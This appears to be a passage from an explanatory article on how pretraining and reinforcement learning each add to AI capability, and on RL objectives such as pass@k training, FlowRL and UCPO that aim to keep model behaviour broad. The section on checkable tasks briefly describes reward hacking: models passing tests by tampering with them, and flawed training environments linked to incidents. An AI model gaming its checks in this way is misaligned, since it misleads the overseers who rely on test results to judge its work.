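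The factor of seven depends on how the trend is fitted, and other choices give anything from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR also found no matching break in two broad capability indices, Epoch AI's and its own, although better prediction should presumably have shown up there. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how efficiently they use additional output tokens. If more efficient token use drove the earlier gains and better prediction drove the later ones, capability could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped.

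Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model had a sharply lower loss and was markedly more capable. This fits the view that better prediction makes models more capable, but Anthropic may have improved its RL at the same time.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for OpenAI's break, arguing that the company had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years before its accumulated research took effect in a few months. If so, OpenAI relied on RL from 2024 to 2025 partly because its pretraining had stalled, and the division of gains in those years reflects one company's difficulties as well as the relative value of the two methods.

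Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. In the description that best fit the data, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The timing also differed between companies. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer began in 2024, notes that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. It raises the possibility that large-scale RL reached Anthropic later. If so, two companies would have sped up by a similar amount after the same change, which is stronger evidence for the effect of RL than one industry-wide acceleration. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so this explanation requires a delay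 before its RL became large enough to matter. Alternatively, AI agents helping with Anthropic's research may have caused the later acceleration.

### What the 2026 proofs can and can't show

The most impressive result of combining pretraining and reinforcement learning is the new mathematics of 2026. Techkoll lists, as one example, an OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture held that a smooth four-dimensional space with the overall form of a sphere must also match the ordinary sphere in the stricter sense that calculus requires. gw infers that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came from GPT-6.2 Astra or from an internal model that shared its pretraining.

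These results show that a system which starts from human text can go beyond what people have already worked out. The finished proofs weren't in that text, but much of the mathematics people use to build proofs was, so the results are compatible with the view that RL combines and extends skills learned in pretraining.

They don't show how much either stage contributed. o3 had extensive RL at a loss of about 0.90, and OpenAI's models started solving open problems only at 0.76, which is some evidence that better prediction was necessary. But OpenAI presumably changed its RL between those models too, so we can't separate the two effects using a threshold based on one company's sequence of models. Separating them would require testing the same 0.76 base model with and without RL, with the same number of attempts at the same open problems, and also applying the newer RL to an older base model.

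The number of attempts matters because a mathematician needs only one correct proof. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts. With 30,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a proof-checking program can pick it out. A famous result may therefore be one of the model's rare successes.

### Tasks that can be checked and rerun

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that RL has worked best on tasks that developers can easily check and rerun. Such tasks suit RL because it needs a score for every attempt, and common methods compare several attempts at the same problem. A program can instantly reset a mathematics problem and compare the answer with a known one. It can also run new software against a set of tests.

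Other tasks fail one or both conditions. A model can write a thousand versions of a poem, but no program can reliably identify the best one. A new company's profit is easy to measure, but it takes years to arrive, and nobody can reset the market for a second attempt. Advice to a patient has both problems, because the outcome may depend on many things besides the advice.

A check that is easy to run must also be reliable, because software that passes its tests by tampering with them earns the full reward. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

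Mathematics and programming alone don't test Patel's point well, because pretraining data also covers both in depth. RL might have succeeded there because the base models were already strong. Robotics gives a better comparison, since the resources needed for an attempt vary enormously within the field, while recordings of robots' motor commands are scarce across all of it.

RL works well for teaching simulated robots to move. A computer can run many copies of a simulated humanoid at once, reset one when it falls, and measure exactly how far it is from a goal. Meta Motivo and the humanoid that learned to vault over a wall both relied on this kind of practice. Neither started from a model trained to predict motor commands.

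Household work with real robots is much harder to repeat. One of the language-model experiments with small add-ons used about 320,000 attempts. If folding a shirt takes five minutes, one robot would need three years of nonstop work to match that. A hundred robots could do it in eleven days, but something would have to judge the result and crumple the shirt again after each attempt. Simulation helps less here because cloth is difficult to model accurately, and a policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

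As Patel's point implies, imitation and pretrained models lead in this area. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former head of research Bob McGrew recalls teaching a robot to play checkers in 2016, when commercial use was very far away. Robots from companies such as Physical Intelligence can now do varied jobs like folding laundry. McGrew credits this progress to language interfaces and vision, both of which come largely from pretraining. This is one expert's judgement on an investor's website, not a controlled comparison with RL.

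Developers are adding RL to robots that first learned by imitation, much as they did with language models. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, used RL to make a pretrained robot-control model better at picking up a can in simulation. One reason to extend this to real robots is that having people correct a robot on every new task takes too much labour.

Imitation makes such practice more efficient. Raising a robot's success rate from 1% to 50% with demonstrations makes each later pass-or-fail result about twelve times as informative on average. The chess experiments counted only the computation each attempt used. When every attempt also takes a robot's time and someone's labour, the best division of the budget should shift towards pretraining and demonstrations.

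## Training objectives meant to keep behaviour broad

The usual RL reward is the same for a correct answer whether it is the model's only solution or one of a hundred. It also gives equal weight to a rise in success rate from 90% to 100% on an easy problem and a rise from 0% to 10% on a hard one. Since 2025, researchers have proposed many objectives that treat these cases differently. A model can be broad because it solves many different problems or because it can produce several solutions to each, and an objective that protects one kind of breadth may not protect the other.

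### Rewarding a set of attempts

Pass@k began as a test score, but it can also serve as the training reward. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) had a model make multiple attempts at each problem, divided the attempts into groups of k, and gave a group a reward of 1 if any of its attempts was correct. With groups of two, the rewards are as follows.

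| The two attempts | Ordinary RL, total reward | Pass@2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0 | 0 |
| One correct | 1 | 1 |
| Both correct | 2 | 1 |

Under a pass@2 objective, a second correct answer earns nothing extra, so the model gains only by making it less likely that both attempts fail. Suppose the summit lies to the left on 60% of days and to the right on 40%, and the walkers can't tell which. Under ordinary reward, the best policy always goes left and succeeds 60% of the time. Pass@2 is highest when each walker independently goes left with a probability of 60%. At least one of two walkers then reaches the summit 76% of the time, but a walker alone succeeds only 52%.

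Under pass@2, which counts a pair of attempts as a success if at least one succeeds, variety is useful when it is uncertain which approach will work. If two approaches always worked, every pair of attempts would succeed whichever of them it used, so the objective would give a model no reason to keep using both.

Rewarding whole groups also rewards wrong attempts that share a group with a correct one. Chen and colleagues reduce this effect by averaging over every group the batch could form. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs succeed. The correct attempt belongs only to successful pairs and gets an advantage (the amount by which training strengthens or weakens it) of +1, while each wrong attempt gets −0.33. If three of the four are correct, every pair succeeds, so the problem has no effect on training.

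They tested the method on logic puzzles with two sizes of Qwen2.5. Scores are percentages.

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary RL | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k RL | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k RL, then ordinary RL | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

The smaller model benefited far more. Much of its improvement came from cryptography puzzles, where its pass@1 was 1.2% after ordinary RL and 96.9% after pass@k RL followed by ordinary RL. The larger model reached 95.8% on these puzzles with ordinary RL alone. Pass@k training therefore seems to have helped the smaller model past a point where the larger model didn't get stuck. The second stage may also have helped just by adding training.

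Chen and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from occasionally rewarding wrong answers. When they gave 10% to 50% of wrong answers the reward for a correct one, performance fell, and it fell further as the share rose.

Training on pass@k favours problems that the model rarely solves. A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises pass@k by k × (1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase, and this factor acts as the problem's weight in training. Ordinary RL gives every problem a weight of 1. At k = 8, the weight is 7.5 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 0.06 for one that it solves half the time, and less than a millionth for one that it solves 90% of the time.

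Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, worked out what this does when a KL penalty of strength β holds the model near its starting point. The optimum has the same form as in ordinary penalised RL, but each problem gets its own penalty strength:

β / (k × (1 − p\*)^(k−1))

Here p\* is the success rate at the optimum. With β at 0.5, the formula gives these success rates.

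| Before training | Ordinary RL | Pass@4 RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 80% | 97% | 81% |

Pass@k training protects breadth across problems. With k = 4, it more than triples the success rate on the hardest problem and barely improves it on the easiest. It doesn't protect breadth among solutions to the same problem, because correct answers keep their original ratio to one another, as in ordinary penalised RL.

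The result also reduces the computation the method needs. The adjustment depends only on a problem's difficulty, so a developer can estimate the starting success rates once and then train with a single attempt per problem. On the hardest level of a standard mathematics test, training this way matched an earlier method that needs at least k new attempts at each problem, and the initial estimates added at most 5% to the training time.

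### Matching a distribution instead of seeking its peak

Another family of methods gives the model a whole distribution as its target. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from a target in which an answer's probability grows with its reward:

target(y) = exp(β × r(y)) / Z

In this formula, a larger β makes the target more peaked, the reverse of its role in the KL penalty. Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a small extra network learns to estimate it. Training then minimises the squared error

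(log Z + log π(y) − β × r(y))²

This can lower the probability of a correct answer that is already overused. Suppose left and right both earn 1 and staying earns 0, so the target gives left and right almost exactly 50% each. If the walkers currently go left 70% of the time, another trip left lowers the probability of going left, even though the trip succeeded. A simple policy gradient would raise that probability.

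In practice, Zhu and colleagues multiply the target by the starting model's probabilities. The target then equals the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, so two equally good answers keep their original ratio instead of becoming equally likely. Walkers who start with a 50/30/20 split end up with different splits under the different objectives.

| Objective | Left / right / stay |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, simple policy gradient | 100 / 0 / 0 |
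| Pass@4 with a KL penalty of 0.5 | 51 / 30 / 19 |
| Reward-shaped target including the starting model, β = 15 | 62.5 / 37.5 / almost 0 |
| Reward-shaped target alone, β = 15 | 50 / 50 / almost 0 |

The working version of FlowRL also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, because training on long answers was otherwise unstable. For answers of 1,000 tokens, this has the same effect on the target as multiplying β by 1,000. This does little harm with pass-or-fail rewards, because correct answers of equal length keep the same relative probabilities, but with graded rewards even a slightly better answer would get nearly all the probability.

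Across six mathematics tests, FlowRL raised the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model to 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO, an older RL method, and 38.3% for GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 35.6% with FlowRL, 32.0% with PPO and 32.5% with GRPO. FlowRL's solutions also scored nearly twice as high as PPO's for diversity, as rated by GPT-4o-mini. The accuracy figures are for single attempts, so the extra variety didn't reduce average accuracy.

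The averages combine uneven results. On one test, AMC 2023, FlowRL scored below both PPO and GRPO at both model sizes, by about 9 to 10 points for the smaller model. On another test, the larger model scored lower after GRPO training than before, so the comparison runs may have been poorly tuned. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, FlowRL led GRPO by 4.7 points with one attempt and by 4.0 with 16. If FlowRL's main advantage were a wider range of solutions, its lead should have grown with more attempts.

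Implementation details mattered as much as the objective. The model trained on attempts from a slightly older version of itself, and without a correction for this, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's.

*GFlowRL* (2026) later applied the same idea to larger models. *LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) develops it by building the target from each answer's advantage instead of its raw reward, and uses no more training compute than GRPO. Li and Li report more accurate and more varied answers in mathematics and programming. According to Lochab and colleagues, LAD preserves the previous policy's proportions among correct answers, so it too would stop a common solution from crowding out a rare one, but would not make the rare one common.

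### Bonuses for entropy, novelty and rare correct answers

An older way to maintain variety is to reward it directly, by adding τ times the policy's entropy to the reward r. The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), which makes equally good answers equally likely. This can fail because a language model can write far more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, each with a reward of 1, and a million wrong ones with a reward of 0. At τ = 0.1, each correct answer is about 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one, but the model is right only 4% of the time. At τ = 0.05, it is right 99.9% of the time.

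Chen and colleagues found that small changes to the entropy bonus can have large effects. A coefficient of 0.005 could make training collapse. Smaller coefficients avoided this but did not match pass@k training, and the models' performance sometimes declined during training.

Researchers have since tried more selective bonuses. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that add entropy to the advantage, and others that favour answers seldom seen in earlier attempts or in the current batch. A common novelty bonus in RL is c/√n, where c is a constant and n is the number of times an answer has appeared, so the bonus for the hundredth appearance is a tenth of the bonus for the first. This helps on a problem the model hasn't solved, because the bonus shrinks each time the model repeats a wrong answer. But if the problem has one correct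 answer and the model already knows it, the same bonus rewards new wrong answers.

In *SetPO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much each attempt adds to the variety of its group. If three attempts solve a problem by algebra and one uses a diagram, removing the diagram solution reduces the variety much more than removing one of the algebraic ones, so the diagram solution earns the largest bonus. They report gains in both pass@1 and pass@k over strong baselines.

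Lochab and colleagues' method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), compares only correct answers with one another. It gives correct answers the same total reinforcement as GRPO but moves some of it from common solutions to rare ones. It aims to make every correct answer equally likely and give incorrect ones zero probability, so the walkers end at 50/50/0. This policy is also the safest if one solution might stop working. If a landslide blocks the left path, 50% of the walkers still succeed, compared with 37.5% if they had kept their original proportions.

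Lochab and colleagues tested UCPO on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, it raised pass@64 by up to 10 points, or three of the 30 problems, while pass@1 remained competitive. The variety of equations in correct solutions rose by up to 45%. The method can't promote a correct solution that never appears among the attempts, so it is better at preserving rare solutions than at discovering new ones.

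Many of these papers use pass@k as their main evidence of variety, although it doesn't show whether the solutions differ. *SPS* (2026) calls it "only an indirect proxy for exploration" and also measures variety more directly, by checking how similar a model's solutions are to one another. By this measure, its method produced more varied solutions than both GRPO and the starting model.

### When variety lowers single-attempt accuracy

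Spreading probability over several answers doesn't reduce accuracy if they are all correct. Accuracy falls when the model doesn't know which answer is correct and hedges between ones that may be wrong, or when practice on hard problems makes it worse at easy ones.

In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on pass@8 in five separate runs. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% on average, while pass@1 (single-attempt accuracy) fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

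Raising the success rate on any single problem raises both pass@1 and pass@8. The two objectives can still conflict because all problems share the same weights. For example, training on a hard problem might lower the success rate on an easy one from 85% to 70%. Pass@1 on the easy problem then falls by 15 points, but pass@8 hardly changes, because the chance that all eight attempts fail rises only from about one in four million to one in 15,000. Training on pass@8 therefore does almost nothing to prevent the drop.

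Barakat and colleagues found signs of such a conflict in two larger models. Updates that helped with hard problems tended to work against average accuracy, and the pass@k weights gave those problems nearly all the influence. They examined only very easy and very hard problems, so the conflict would probably be weaker on an ordinary mixture. They advise developers to increase k cautiously and to check whether the hard problems in their data interfere with the rest.

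Chen and colleagues concluded that exploration and accuracy don't conflict, but their results are mixed. Pass@k training lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 0.7 points relative to ordinary RL, and a model for images and text lost the same amount. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 5 points. It solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles at first, so there were few easy ones for training to neglect, whereas Barakat and colleagues' model already solved 70% of its problems.

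Matrenok and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an older set of mathematics problems and tested them on newer ones from AIME 2026. Training with k at 2 or 4 usually raised single-attempt scores less than ordinary RL did, but led to higher scores when the models could make more attempts. The Qwen model showed the same trade-off on hard programming problems, where the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed.

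Comparisons between the families are harder to find than comparisons with GRPO. *Back to Basics* (2026) tests its method against both FlowRL and GRPO, and reports higher pass@k at a similar pass@1. But a fair ranking would need to use the same model, training problems and number of attempts for every objective, and to measure separately how many problems a model solves and how many ways it can solve each.

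A developer can also turn success over many attempts into single-attempt accuracy. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) did this without changing the training objective. They had a model answer each problem once in the usual way, then sampled eight more answers. They fine-tuned the model on correct answers to the problems it missed at first but solved in at least one of the eight samples.

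On two tests of logical reasoning, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 63% and from 55% to 71%. Fine-tuning on the same number of correct answers chosen at random gave 60% and 69%. Across three models, the selection added an average of 1.6 points over random choice. Qwen2.5-7B barely improved, because extra attempts recovered only about 2% of its test problems.

The benefit came from problems that the model solved within a few attempts, while those that needed more attempts added nothing overall. Pass@k training gives the most weight to those harder problems. The chosen examples excluded problems that the model already solved at the first attempt, and Llama then failed more of those than it did after training on a random selection. Training on every correct answer gave the highest accuracy but used at least three times as many problems.

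### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

All these objectives still need a task and a way to score the answer. Two methods from 2025 take both from ordinary text. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, whose developers included researchers at Microsoft, a model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token, and earns a reward if the prediction matches the text. RLP, from NVIDIA, rewards the reasoning by how much it improves the prediction:

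reward = log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p(next token | text so far)

The second term comes from a slightly older copy of the model that predicts without reasoning first. Suppose a page contains "17 × 24 = 408". The older copy gives "408" a probability of 5%, and the current model gives it 80% after working out the product. Reasoning has made the correct continuation 16 times as likely, so the reward is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If reasoning halves the probability of the next token, the reward is −1 bit.

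These methods combine elements of pretraining and RL. The text supplies the right answer, as in pretraining, but the model generates its own reasoning, and training reinforces that reasoning according to a reward, as in RL. No person has to write tasks or check answers, and RLP's reward carries more information than a pass or fail.

The choice of reward affects breadth even here. Suppose the text records which way the walkers went, with the usual 50/30/20 split, and nothing earlier in the text helps predict the direction. A model that must name one direction and earns 1 for a match does best by always naming left, which is correct half the time. If it named each direction as often as the walkers took it, it would be correct only 38% of the time. An exact-match reward therefore favours a narrow policy. RLP scores the probability that the model gives to the true continuation, and the average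 reward is highest when the model predicts the 50/30/20 split. The predictions can stay as broad as in ordinary pretraining, although the reasoning behind them may still become more uniform.

Writing the reasoning takes extra computation. A model that writes eight passages of 200 tokens for each prediction generates 1,600 tokens to learn from one token of text. NVIDIA's team nevertheless reported that RLP did better on mathematics and science tests than further ordinary pretraining with the same amount of compute. Those tests measure reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whether the model keeps the full range of authors and styles that it learned from text. Both methods also add reward late in pretraining, to models that have already learned language by prediction, so their results give little support to the proposal by Han, Pari and colleagues to train on reward from the start.

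### One continual objective instead of stages

In June 2026 Nando de Freitas, one of the researchers behind Gato, proposed replacing the staged pipeline with a single continual, interactive objective. An agent that acts throughout its training would see the results of its own mistakes, which recordings don't show. It also wouldn't have to correct habits learned during a long first stage without acting.

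But a separate pretraining stage also helps keep behaviour broad, because the recordings it uses don't depend on what the model does. Vedder argues that pretraining on ever more web pages worked because almost every new page contained something new, which kept models from memorising their data. An agent that gathers its own data gets new material only if it keeps exploring. Training with a single objective would therefore need a way to keep the agent exploring, or a steady supply of other people's recordings.

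A continual learner must also keep its old skills while it learns new ones. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton describes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, as "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter model that never stops learning, but they have not yet shown that these ideas cure forgetting at that size.

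Vedder expects robotics to keep training in stages, following the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then RL in simulation. On this view, the main remaining research problem is to build simulations from real settings and transfer what robots learn in them to the real world. An agent with a single objective would instead have to decide throughout training whether to learn from recordings or from practice, which is harder to obtain.
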